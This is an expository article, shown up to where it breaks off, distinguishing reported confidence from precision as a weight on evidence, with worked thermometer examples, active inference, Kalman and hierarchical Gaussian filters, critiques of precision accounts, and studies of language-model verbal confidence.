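# Reported Confidence and Precision Weighting in Brains and Language Models

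## Two meanings of confidence

Researchers studying brains or artificial intelligence use the word "confidence" for two different quantities. One is a score attached to an answer, such as "90% sure". The other is a weight on evidence, usually called precision in neuroscience, which determines how much a new observation changes a belief. The two are easy to confuse because both concern uncertainty and both tend to be high when the evidence is clear.

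An everyday example shows the difference between the two meanings. Someone walks into a room and guesses that it is 20 degrees, but a thermometer reads 24. The person trusts the thermometer about three times as much as the guess, and so settles on 23. A friend then asks how sure the person is that it is above 22 degrees. The person thinks 23 could easily be off by a degree either way, and answers "about 84%".

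The person's trust in the thermometer affected the estimate. If a less reliable thermometer had shown the same 24 degrees, the person might have moved only to 21. The 84% describes an estimate the person had already made, and they would have believed 23 even if the friend had asked nothing. If the friend had asked about 18 degrees, the answer would have been "practically certain", and for 24 degrees it would have been "I doubt it", but the estimate would still have been 23.

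### Precision, a weight on errors

In this field a prediction need not concern the future. It is whatever a system expects a signal to be, so the guess of 20 degrees counts as a prediction of the thermometer reading. The prediction error is the difference between what arrives and what the system expected, here four degrees. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a review of how such errors may figure in mental disorders, gives the simplest rule for using one:

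$$\Delta\hat{\mu} = \eta\,\epsilon$$

The estimate changes by a fraction $\eta$ of the error $\epsilon$, called the learning rate. The person in the room changed their estimate by three degrees when the error was four, so the learning rate was three quarters.

Precision sets that fraction. It is the inverse of variance. A thermometer whose readings scatter widely around the true temperature has high variance and low precision, so its errors should get little weight. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, describe sensory precision as modulating the gain of prediction errors, where gain is the factor that multiplies a signal. They compare it to the Kalman gain, the weight a tracking filter gives to each new measurement. *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* says that precision determines the balance between evidence and prior belief,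 so a reading from an imprecise thermometer can still outweigh a guess that is even less precise.

In *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe precision as "How much do I trust this information" and stress that the brain has to estimate it. A thermometer reading of 24 doesn't show whether the thermometer is reliable, so trust in the thermometer is also a belief that can be wrong.

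Much of this vocabulary comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, the brain models the causes of its sensations, and perception and action both keep prediction errors small. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* describes two ways to reduce an error, which are revising the prediction to fit the sensation and acting to bring about the predicted sensation. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) simulates an agent in a temperature gradient, where the agent's desired temperature enters the mathematics as an expectation. When the agent cannot move, it infers a temperature between the desired one and the sensed one. Being able to move gives it another way to reduce the mismatch.

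In such models, precision affects the agent's behavior without anyone asking it a question. Parr and Friston simulated eye movements over a scene with four objects and gave the agent no preference for any outcome, so it looked around only to reduce uncertainty. When the agent's model assigned a low precision to one corner of the scene, the agent looked there less, because an observation from that corner would hardly change its beliefs. Their model also has a policy precision. A policy is a sequence of actions, and policy precision sets how strongly the agent prefers the best-rated one. Parr and Friston call this parameter the "confidence (or precision)" of beliefs about policies. This usage is harmless among specialists, but it causes confusion when a reader assumes that a chatbot's "90% sure" refers to the same thing.

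### Confidence in an answer

Reported confidence is a score, in words or numbers, for how likely a given answer is to be correct. Researchers evaluate these scores on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes both. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated speaker says "75%" about many answers, about 75% of them are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

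A system can be good at calibration and poor at discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Steyvers and Peters show a pattern closer to the opposite in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence was fairly good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.778), but it was well above the model's accuracy.

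Neither measure shows whether or how the system uses the score. An engineer can copy a model's scores into a spreadsheet and rescale them to match the hit rate, which makes them very well calibrated without changing the model. The scores in the spreadsheet are a readout, meaning a measurement of a system's state that the system may or may not use.

Computational neuroscientists have proposed calling the two quantities certainty and confidence. Certainty is how tightly belief is concentrated around a value of any variable, such as a room's temperature or a car's direction. It exists before any choice, and a brain needs a separate certainty for each variable it tracks. Confidence is the probability that a particular choice or proposition is correct, given the evidence. It requires a choice, even an unspoken one. If a question has four possible answers, a person's belief assigns a probability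 to each, and confidence is the probability of the answer they picked. Precision, defined as inverse variance, is a measure of certainty.

That single number leaves out how precise the underlying belief is. Suppose one person believes a room is at 23 degrees, give or take one, and another, whose thermostat may have failed, believes it is at 32, give or take ten. Both should be 84% confident that the room is above 22 degrees, and they need nothing more to bet on that question. But if a new thermometer reads 20, the first person should change their estimate a little and the second should change theirs a lot. Confidence alone is therefore not enough to determine how much weight to give the next reading.

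*Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience* (Denison, 2017) makes the related point that a person's confidence about a single percept can vary with the question. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight may be very confident that it is red rather than blue, but much less confident that it is scarlet rather than crimson. Denison places precision in the first of the four steps that confidence requires: representing what is there, specifying a question, specifying the possible answers, and assigning probabilities to them.

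Denison was answering the philosopher John Morrison, who holds that perceptual experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence. Morrison replied in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization* that they mostly disagree about how to use words, including "confidence". That seems fair as far as it goes, since people can call the first step confidence as long as they distinguish it from the fourth. Whether perception automatically sorts things into categories matters more here, and Morrison considers this one of the substantive disagreements. If it does, some answers and their probabilities would exist before anyone asks a question, so confidence would not always require one.

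The two quantities are also related. Someone who knows the thermometer is unreliable has reason to rely on it less and to express less confidence in the temperature. Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, note that in Bayesian models of the mind, estimates of precision both guide perception and are used to build the feeling of confidence. A shared source would explain why the two quantities often rise and fall together, but a report of confidence would still not be a weight on evidence.

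### Two senses of post hoc

People who doubt that a reported score means much often call it post hoc, which can mean either that the system computed the score after the answer or that the score has no effect on the answer. The 84% in the thermometer case is post hoc in both senses, which is why the two are easy to confuse.

The timing of information about reliability doesn't determine whether it affects the final answer. Suppose the person had felt only 55% sure and had checked a second thermometer before telling the friend anything. That confidence came after the first estimate but still changed the final answer. Or suppose the thermometer has a battery light that dims when its readings are about to go wrong, but nobody looks at it. The light carries information about reliability before the person forms an estimate, but it doesn't affect the estimate.

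Another reason timing matters in experiments on people is that participants keep gathering evidence after they choose, so a later rating may rest on evidence that did not affect the choice. *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception* therefore collected the rating before the decision.

A language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can give an answer, then receive a request for a confidence score, then give the score. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) conclude that stated confidence is "not post-hoc reconstruction". They mean that the model forms an evaluation around the end of its answer and stores it, rather than building one from scratch on request. The evaluation therefore comes before the request but after most of the answer. This timing does not establish whether the evaluation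 affects the answer.

### Four tests for a confidence signal

To tell whether a given signal is a readout or works as precision, one can put four questions to it:

1. Target: is the signal about the reliability of a source, or about the correctness of an output?
2. Timing: is it available before the update that it is meant to affect?
3. Belief change: if someone changes the signal and keeps the evidence fixed, does the change in belief grow or shrink in proportion?
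4. Learning: does the signal alter how much the system learns?

Trust in the thermometer meets the first three criteria. It concerns the instrument, it existed before the estimate, and greater trust would have moved the estimate closer to 24. Whether it also governs learning depends on what the person takes away from the visit. The 84% concerns whether "above 22" is true, and it came after the estimate and did not change it.

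The belief-change test is the most demanding because many things other than precision can change a belief. If the friend had whispered, "It's warmer than you think," the estimate might have risen by a degree whatever the thermometer showed. The whisper would add a constant to the estimate, whereas precision multiplies the error, which is the difference between the reading and the guess. If the reading had matched the guess exactly, trusting the thermometer more would not have changed the estimate. An experimenter who turns a signal up and sees belief rise should therefore check that the effect scales with the error and reverses when the evidence points the other way.

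Learning is separate from making a single estimate. If the person remembers that this room tends to be warmer than it looks, they will start from a better guess next time. A system could weigh evidence sensibly on each occasion without retaining any of it. In a language model, the corresponding difference is between using the text in its input and changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

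Neuroscience has a precedent for such tests. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) propose four criteria for the claim that some brain activity represents uncertainty. The activity should vary with uncertainty (sensitivity), even when a confounding feature such as image contrast stays fixed (specificity). It should not change with irrelevant features (invariance), and changes in it should accompany changes in behaviour (functionality). Researchers can combine the criteria by holding the image fixed and testing whether the uncertainty decoded from the brain still predicts what the subject does. If it does, the image alone cannot explain the link. Walker and colleagues grant that claims about representation are ultimately causal, while much of the evidence is correlational. Their functionality criterion is also broader than the belief-change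 test, since a signal may shape behaviour without weighting any evidence.

Suppose a person opens the window whenever they are at least 80% sure that the room is above 22 degrees. They estimate that it is 23 degrees and are 84% sure that it is above 22, so they open the window. Their confidence is about an output, comes after the estimate and does not change it, so it is not precision. It still affects behavior, because it determines whether they open the window. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studies language models using a scheme of this type, in which the model compares its confidence with a threshold and either answers or abstains.

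Their scheme also has a parameter, which they call policy temperature, for how abruptly behaviour switches near the threshold. A lower temperature makes the switch sharper. In Parr and Friston's model, policy precision is an inverse temperature over courses of action. So if anything in the threshold scheme resembles policy precision, it is the sharpness of the switch. The confidence score is only an input to the rule. Opening a window also changes the person's estimate indirectly, because it cools the room and so changes the next reading. The belief-change test keeps the evidence fixed so that nobody mistakes this indirect effect for a change in weighting.

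## How precision sets the size of a belief update

The person in the room moved three quarters of the way from their guess to the thermometer reading because they trusted the thermometer three times as much as the guess. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, gives this fraction if the guess and the thermometer's noise both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

### The Gaussian update

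Let $m$ be the guess, or prior mean, and $y$ the reading. The prior precision $\lambda_p$ is one divided by the variance of the guess, and the evidence precision $\lambda_e$ is one divided by the variance of the thermometer's noise.

For every possible temperature $x$, Bayes' rule multiplies two numbers: how plausible $x$ was beforehand, and how likely the reading would be if the room really were at $x$. Multiplying two Gaussian curves adds their exponents, which gives

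$$p(x \mid y) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\lambda_p (x-m)^2 + \lambda_e (y-x)^2\right]\right)$$

The best estimate $\hat{x}$ is the temperature that makes the bracket smallest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

$$\lambda_p(\hat{x}-m) = \lambda_e(y-\hat{x})$$

Each side is a distance multiplied by a precision, so the estimate settles where the pull of the guess equals the pull of the reading. Solving for $\hat{x}$ gives the update:

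$$\hat{x} = m + \frac{\lambda_e}{\lambda_e+\lambda_p}\,(y-m)$$

The new mean is the prior mean plus the prediction error multiplied by the evidence's share of the total precision. The new belief's precision is the sum of the prior and evidence precisions, $\lambda_p+\lambda_e$, so evidence that exactly matches the prior mean still makes the belief more precise.

Suppose the guess is 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 (a precision of 0.25), and the thermometer reads 26. The prediction error is 6 degrees whichever thermometer gives that reading, but how much it changes the guess depends on how noisy the thermometer is.

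| | Precise thermometer | Noisy thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise | 1 | 4 |
| Evidence precision | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Weight on the error | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New estimate | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| Standard deviation of new belief | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Chance of "above 22" | 0.999 | 0.33 |

The bottom row is a reported confidence, which the person calculates as the share of the finished belief that lies above 22. Changing it from 0.33 to 0.95 would not change the estimate of 21.2 or the weight given to the next reading.

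Editing the precision has a different effect, which depends on the reading. With the reading at 26, raising the precision from 0.0625 to 1 moves the estimate from 21.2 to 24.8 and raises the chance of "above 22". With a reading of 14, the same edit moves the estimate down from 18.8 to 15.2. With a reading of 20, which matches the guess, the estimate stays the same, but the chance of "above 22" still drops from about 13% to 1%, because a more precise reading that agrees with the guess makes values far from it less likely.

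The weight depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026), a review of predictive coding, similarly describes the Kalman gain as effectively a ratio between the precision of sensory errors and that of errors about the underlying state. A person whose guess had a standard deviation of 4 and whose thermometer had one of 2 would therefore also arrive at 24.8, so the estimates alone could not distinguish the two people. The person with the larger standard deviations would be less sure, though, and would put the chance of "above 22" at 94%.

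### Estimating the precision

The calculation so far assumed that both precisions were known, but a brain has to estimate them, along with the quantities they describe. *The dysconnection hypothesis* (Friston, Brown and colleagues, 2016) compares estimating precision to adjusting the volume of competing channels, where the right volume depends on the context.

Active inference handles the estimation with the same quantity that it uses for everything else, free energy, which is an upper bound on how surprising the observations are under the system's model. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, gives a simple form for an error $\epsilon$ with precision $\lambda$:

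$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda\epsilon^2 - \log\lambda\right)$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian probability density at the observed error. To find the best precision, differentiate with respect to $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\epsilon^2 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

This derivative is zero when $\lambda = 1/\epsilon^2$, and the second derivative is positive, so the point is a minimum. With many errors, the average squared error replaces $\epsilon^2$, so the best precision is the inverse of the errors' observed variance.

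Suppose the person checks the noisy thermometer five times against one they know is accurate, and finds errors of 6, −5, 3, −3 and −1 degrees. The squared errors average 16, so $F$ is lowest at a precision of 1/16, or 0.0625, where it averages about 1.9 per reading. Treating the thermometer as precise, with $\lambda = 1$, raises $F$ to 8 because the errors are weighted more heavily. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 shrinks the error term to 0.008, but the log term adds about 3.5.

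Without the log term, the best precision would be zero, and the system could get rid of all its errors by giving them no weight. The term arises because the area under a probability curve is always one, so a wide curve has to be low. Someone who expects a thermometer to show anything from −100 to 100 will never be badly wrong, but they give very little probability to each possible reading, including the one that appears.

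The same free energy also yields the Gaussian update. If the precisions are held fixed and the estimate varies, only the two squared errors in the bracket above change, and minimizing them gives the same $\hat{x}$. Minimizing free energy can therefore set both the estimate and the weights. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* presents a neural model that works this way, learning both means and variances and dividing each error by its variance.

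However, a single error isn't enough to estimate precision well. A gap of six degrees between guess and reading would suggest a precision of 1/36, and it would not show whether the thermometer or the guess was inaccurate. A system can average over many errors, but that is slow if reliability changes with the situation, as it does for vision at nightfall. Learning what precision to expect in each situation would be faster.

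### A model that predicts its own reliability

Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, built a model of the cortex in which precision sets the size of belief updates. Cortical areas form a hierarchy, and each area sends the one below it a prediction of the lower area's activity and a precision for that prediction. They call the precision "confidence", but note that they don't mean the feeling of confidence.

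Most earlier models treated precision as a fixed parameter. In this model, it depends on what the higher area currently represents, so it can change as quickly as the representation does. In the paper's example, an area that represents a forest confidently predicts trees, while one that represents a city neighborhood predicts them less confidently.

For each neuron, the model then multiplies the errors from below by the precision of the prediction they contradict, and divides the total by the precision of the prediction from above. In the thermometer case, this would be the earlier balance between guess and reading, with both sides divided by the prior precision.

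The connections that carry precision learn from what Granier and colleagues call a second-order error:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - \epsilon^2\right)$$

This is the slope of $F$ from the previous calculation with its sign reversed. When the squared errors are larger than the precision implies, $\delta$ is negative and the precision falls. When they are smaller, $\delta$ is positive and the precision rises. When the precision is right, $\delta$ averages zero. Beyond a single update, precision also affects how much learning changes the connections that carry the predictions.

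Second-order errors also travel up the hierarchy and change what the higher areas represent. Granier and colleagues tested this with a tiny simulated network that had to sort points into two classes with the same average position but different spreads. The network with second-order errors could do the task, but standard predictive coding could not, because it picks the class whose average is nearest to the point.

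They propose an experiment on the same principle. A subject sees angles of 38, 40 and 42 degrees in one context and 10, 40 and 70 in another, and has to work out which context it is. Both sets average 40, so an angle of 70 gives an error of 30 in either. Putting the two variances into the formula for $F$ gives about 169 for the narrow context and 4 for the wide one, which clearly favors the wide context. An angle of exactly 40 gives no error in either context, but it still favors the narrow one, where $F$ is 0.5 compared with 3.2 in the wide one. That difference comes entirely from the log term.

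### Sensory, prior and policy precision

Inverse variance suits quantities such as temperature. It doesn't suit a choice among unordered alternatives, such as which of three objects is in a corner of a scene. For these cases, Parr and Friston's 2017 model uses a table of probabilities $A$ that gives the chance of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. Sensory precision, $\zeta$, sharpens or flattens the table:

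$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{A_{os}^{\,\zeta}}{\sum_{o'} A_{o's}^{\,\zeta}}$$

Suppose a lamp is red 80% of the time when a room is warm and 20% of the time when it is cool, and is otherwise green. A person starts out thinking that warm and cool are equally likely, then sees that the lamp is red. With $\zeta = 1$, the table is unchanged, and the person becomes 80% sure that the room is warm. With $\zeta = 2$, the 80% in the table becomes 94%, and the person's belief that the room is warm is also 94%. With $\zeta = 0.5$, both are 67%. With $\zeta = 0$, the lamp carries no information, so the belief stays at 50%. In this symmetrical example, $\zeta$ multiplies the evidence on the log-odds scale, and a green lamp would shift the belief equally far toward cool. It therefore has the same role as evidence precision in the Gaussian case.

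In a changing world, the prior for each moment comes from the belief a moment earlier. How reliable that belief remains depends on the precision of state transitions, which is high when the world changes predictably. If a room has a 90% chance of staying the same over an hour, a 90% belief that it is warm falls to 82% after an hour without a new observation. Parr and Friston found that this precision affected where their simulated agent looked. The agent had little to gain from looking again at an object it had just inspected until the object might have changed, and it returned sooner to objects it believed were changeable.

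Policy precision, $\gamma$, controls how strongly an agent favors the policies with better scores. Active inference scores each policy by its expected free energy, $G$, which is lower for policies that should bring preferred outcomes or reduce uncertainty. The probability of choosing a policy is proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$. Suppose opening the window scores 1 and leaving it shut scores 2. The agent opens the window 50% of the time with $\gamma = 0$, 73% with $\gamma = 1$, and 98% with $\gamma = 4$. Raising $\gamma$ makes the agent more decisive without changing its ranking of the policies, its belief about the temperature, or the weight it gives a thermometer reading.

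Saying that a system "has low precision" predicts very little unless one also says which precision is low. Limanowski and colleagues describe simulated damage to a model arm that had to point at whichever of three targets was highlighted. When the modelers set sensory precision too high, the arm moved fairly normally but had exaggerated tendon reflexes. When they lowered policy precision, it hardly moved and hovered between the targets. When they lowered the precision linking target choice to movement planning, the arm reached each new target, but only after a long delay.

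### Proposals about the brain

Theorists usually propose that precision corresponds to the gain of the neurons that signal prediction errors, and they identify these neurons with pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex. The more precise the error, the more strongly these cells respond to a given input. Friston and colleagues think this may explain why the cells have so many mechanisms for controlling gain, including receptors for dopamine.

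Parr and Friston also matched each kind of precision to a neuromodulator, a chemical that a few small groups of neurons release across much of the brain. They linked acetylcholine to sensory precision, noradrenaline to the precision of state transitions, and dopamine to policy precision. They described their detailed mapping onto brain anatomy as speculative.

There is some evidence for these pairings. According to Limanowski and colleagues, a drug study that manipulated all three chemicals broadly supported the scheme, and models of pupil size, which is related to noradrenaline, fit noradrenaline's proposed role in tracking change. But they note that such joint studies are rare, that serotonin's role is unclear, and that changes in gain may serve computations other than precision. Synchronized rhythms between brain areas might also carry precision, with or without neuromodulators.

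Dopamine is the most contested case, because many neuroscientists have long held that it signals reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Friston and Parr reply that an unexpected reward should also raise confidence in the current plan, so the two accounts often predict the same response. To separate the accounts, they cite evidence that dopamine is released after cues that inform a choice but bring no reward, and that medication improves movement in Parkinson's disease before any learning could have taken place. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* takes a middle position by modeling reward prediction errors that are scaled by noise, so that one signal could both carry an error and reflect its precision.

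In active inference, a movement begins with a prediction that the limb is already moving, and reflexes then make the prediction true. Accurate sensations that the limb is still would correct the prediction and prevent the movement, so the brain must briefly lower their precision. Limanowski and colleagues cite recordings in which the brain's response to mild electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm shrinks just before and during movement. In Parkinson's patients who have difficulty starting movements, the response shrinks normally when they are on dopamine medication but less or not at all when they are off it. The recordings are consistent with active inference, but theories in which motor commands cause movement also predict weaker sensations.

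Granier and colleagues predict that one type of inhibitory neuron, the VIP interneuron, carries the precision signal and releases error neurons from inhibition, and that one class of upper-layer pyramidal cell signals second-order errors. They also expect larger error responses to touch when a cue indicates that touch matters and vision doesn't. They admit that their circuit needs implausibly exact one-to-one connections between cells, and that it is unclear how second-order errors would reach all the connections that have to learn from them. They also note a similarity to attention in transformers, the networks behind language models.

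### The objection that precision can fit anything

If a person estimates the temperature at 20, reads 26 on a thermometer, and revises the estimate to 21.2, some pair of precisions for the estimate and the reading will fit that change, but another pair would have fit a change to 25. Critics argue that in much of the literature on precision, researchers choose the weights after seeing the result.

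Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, describe this danger as treating precision as a "magic modulator". One of their main examples is schizophrenia. People with the condition are less prone to some illusions, such as seeing the hollow side of a mask as an ordinary face, which theorists attribute to weak priors. But hallucinations seem to require strong priors, so the theorists propose weak priors at low levels of the hierarchy and strong ones at high levels. Litwin and Miłkowski object that this contradicts the theory, in which each level is supposed to influence only its neighbors. A strong belief at the top would have to act through the weak level in between.

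Friston and colleagues attribute the resistance to illusions to sensory errors that are too precise, rather than to priors that are too weak. Both explanations can give exactly the same weight in the Gaussian update, so measuring the estimates alone could not distinguish them. Confidence reports could in principle help, since overprecise senses should make people surer of what they perceive, while weak priors should make them less sure.

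Litwin and Miłkowski also criticize theorists for moving from precision, a quantity in a model, to the feeling of confidence without describing a mechanism that connects the two. Solms is open to similar criticism because he identifies adjusting precision with affect, or feeling. The equation for $F$ does not support this identification, since it would hold equally for a system without feelings, such as a spreadsheet.

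Defenders of the theory grant part of the objection about flexibility. Friston and Parr cite the complete class theorems, mathematical results that researchers have widely taken to mean that any behavior is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. They see this as useful in psychiatry, where a clinician can ask which beliefs would make a patient's behavior reasonable. But if every behavior fits some set of beliefs, finding a set that fits a particular behavior is not evidence for the theory.

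The better reply is formal model comparison. Researchers fit several models to the same data and compare their evidence, a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity. A model with adjustable precision must therefore predict the data well enough to offset the penalty for its added complexity. This constrains the choice of weights, but only among the models the researchers included.

Litwin and Miłkowski illustrate the problem with a 2015 study by Limanowski and Blankenburg of the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. The study compared nine models of how brain areas influence one another, and one model won clearly. Limanowski and Blankenburg took the result as support for predictive coding, but they had not said beforehand which of the nine models would count against the theory. Litwin and Miłkowski argue that a similar explanation would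 have fit models that lost. In a later paper, *Testable or bust* (2022), Miłkowski and Litwin conclude that predictive processing is a modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, rather than a unifying theory.

Explanations that appeal to precision can be tested, because changing precision can have more than one effect. Predictive coding ordinarily implies a weaker brain response to an expected stimulus. When experimenters find a stronger one, a defender of the theory can say that the expected stimulus had higher precision. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?*, accept that higher precision can reverse the predicted pattern, but they show that it also makes the response earlier and raises its frequency. Higher precision therefore can't explain a response that is larger but no earlier.

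The schizophrenia models also do better here than most. Litwin and Miłkowski praise them for making clear predictions, and the researchers who built them for calling for revisions when the data don't fit. To test the thermometer example in the same way, an experimenter could estimate a person's two precisions from one set of readings, then use them unchanged to predict how far the person's belief will move on the next set.

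## How precision sets the rate of learning

Someone who reads a thermometer once has to decide only how far to trust it. If they read it every hour, they also have to consider that the temperature may have changed since the last reading. An accurate estimate at noon may be out of date by one o'clock, so the right learning rate depends on how fast the temperature changes as well as how noisy the thermometer is.

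### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts in random steps when the measurements are noisy. It uses three variances. $P$ is the uncertainty of the estimate after the last reading, $q$ is how much the quantity drifts between readings, and $r$ is the noise in each reading. Drift adds uncertainty, so by the time a new reading arrives, the variance of the old estimate has grown to $P+q$. Using that as the prior variance in the single-step Gaussian update gives the learning rate, or Kalman gain:

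$$K = \frac{P+q}{P+q+r}$$

The estimate changes by $K$ times the prediction error. Its variance then shrinks to $(1-K)(P+q)$, which becomes the $P$ for the next reading.

In the table below, all three rooms start with $P=1$.

| | Steady room | Drifting room | Drifting room, noisier thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, $q$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Noise, $r$ | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Learning rate, first reading | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
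| Learning rate, second reading | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Learning rate in the long run | 0 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

If the first reading is five degrees above the estimate, the person should raise the estimate by one degree in the steady room and by three in the drifting room. With the noisier thermometer, they should again raise it by only one. Drift speeds up learning because it makes the old estimate less reliable, and noise slows it down because it makes the new reading less reliable.

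The first and third rooms start with the same learning rate, but the rates soon diverge. In the first room, the temperature is steady, so every reading measures the same temperature. The estimate keeps getting more precise, and the learning rate falls from 1/5 to 1/6 to 1/7. In the third room, the temperature drifts, so old readings go out of date. The starting variance of 1 was too low to maintain there, so the learning rate rises until the information gained from each reading balances the information lost to drift.

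Drift and noise are hard to tell apart because both produce large errors. When the thermometer jumps from 20 to 26, the person should change their estimate a lot if the room has warmed and only a little if the reading was a fluke. The next readings help the person tell which happened, because only a real change persists.

The basic Kalman filter can't use this clue to adjust its learning rate. Someone has to supply $q$ and $r$ in advance, and the learning rates in the table would be the same whatever the thermometer showed. Suppose the learning rate has fallen to 1/50 under the steady-room settings, and then someone opens a window and the room cools by ten degrees. Even if the next ten readings all show the new temperature exactly, the estimate will fall by only 1.7 degrees.

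### Estimating volatility

A better filter would detect that the room had become less stable. The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter (HGF) does this by adding a level that estimates volatility, or how much the tracked quantity tends to change per unit of time. Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced it in 2011 with three levels. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) extended it to any number of levels.

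The bottom level works like a Kalman filter, except that a changing quantity $v$ replaces the fixed drift $q$:

$$v = \exp(\kappa x_2 + \omega)$$

Here $x_2$ is the state of the level above, $\omega$ sets the baseline volatility, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the upper level affects the lower one. The exponential keeps the variance positive. The state $x_2$ also drifts, at a rate set by the next level up or, at the top of the hierarchy, by a constant.

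The upper level never observes volatility directly. It learns from a volatility prediction error, which compares the uncertainty the filter predicted with what it found:

$$\delta = \frac{P_{\text{new}} + (\text{change in estimate})^2}{P + v} - 1$$

In the drifting room, with $v=5$, the predicted variance is 6, the learning rate is 0.6, and the variance after the first reading is 2.4. If that reading is ten degrees from the prediction, the estimate changes by six degrees and $\delta$ is 5.4, so the filter raises its estimate of volatility. If the reading is only one degree from the prediction, $\delta$ is −0.54 and the volatility estimate falls. $\delta$ is zero when the error is about 3.2 degrees, the typical size the filter predicted. This makes $\delta$ much like the second-order error in Granier and colleagues' cortical model.

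The filter weights the surprising reading using its old volatility estimate, then uses the new estimate for the next reading. If the ten-degree surprise led the filter to double $v$ to 10, its next learning rate would be 0.76 instead of 0.65.

Every level follows the same pattern. The belief at level $i$ changes by an amount

$$\Delta\mu_i \propto \frac{\hat{\lambda}_{i-1}}{\lambda_i}\,\delta_{i-1}$$

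where $\delta_{i-1}$ is the error from the level below, $\hat{\lambda}_{i-1}$ is the precision of the prediction about that level, and $\lambda_i$ is the precision of the belief being updated. At the bottom level, the precision of the reading itself goes in the numerator. As in the single-step update, raising the numerator speeds up learning and raising the denominator slows it down, so it is ambiguous to say that a system learns faster when it is "more confident". Confidence in the thermometer should speed up learning about the temperature, and confidence in the current estimate should slow it down.

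The same precision can also have opposite effects at different levels. A person who is very sure of the room's temperature should change that estimate only a little when one reading is far off. But that reading should change their estimate of the room's volatility more than it would if they were less sure of the temperature. The full equation also scales the volatility update by the share of the filter's uncertainty that comes from drift, which is five sixths in the drifting room.

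An agent that underestimates noise can overestimate volatility. Mathys and colleagues gave two simulated agents the same sequence of noisy signals and had them infer which of two states had produced each one. The agents differed only in how noisy they assumed the signals were. The agent that assumed too little noise mistook random scatter for real change, so its volatility estimate was higher and its beliefs changed more. The agent that assumed the correct noise level attributed most of the scatter to noise, and its volatility estimate kept falling.

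The HGF approximates exact Bayesian inference, and the approximation can break down. If the constant at the top of the hierarchy is too large, an update can make a precision negative, which is meaningless because precision is the inverse of variance. Modelers therefore set an upper limit on the constant.

### Volatility and noise in human learning

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world is less stable. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, one color was correct 80% of the time, but which color that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. The two colors also carried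 different rewards, so people sometimes had good reason to choose the one they thought less likely to be correct.

The researchers estimated each person's learning rate by fitting a simple learning rule to their choices in the later part of each phase. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, a difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 in 200 such experiments. The average rates were within one standard error of those of a Bayesian learner that estimated volatility as it went.

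That learner had no learning rate fitted to people's choices, yet it predicted 87% of them. Behrens and colleagues compared it with a model that fitted one learning rate per person, which predicted 85%, and a model that fitted a separate rate for each person in each phase, which predicted 86%. These margins are small, but the Bayesian learner had fewer fitted parameters and explained why the learning rate should change.

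In a second experiment, another 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw the outcome of a trial, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was higher if the Bayesian learner's volatility estimate was higher. People who showed a stronger effect also had higher average learning rates. But with only 120 trials, the difference in learning rate between the phases was no more than a trend. The activity was related to volatility at the moment when people should be learning from an outcome, but the scans can't show that it controls the learning rate.

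The behavioral result has another possible explanation. Volatile phases produce runs of surprising outcomes, and people might learn faster after large errors without estimating volatility. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* describes a task that can separate a learned weight from a reaction to recent errors. Fifty people dropped a cage to catch crabs at six locations around an island. At some locations, the center of the crabs' range varied widely between visits, but the crabs always appeared close to it. At others, the center varied little, but the crabs were widely scattered around it.

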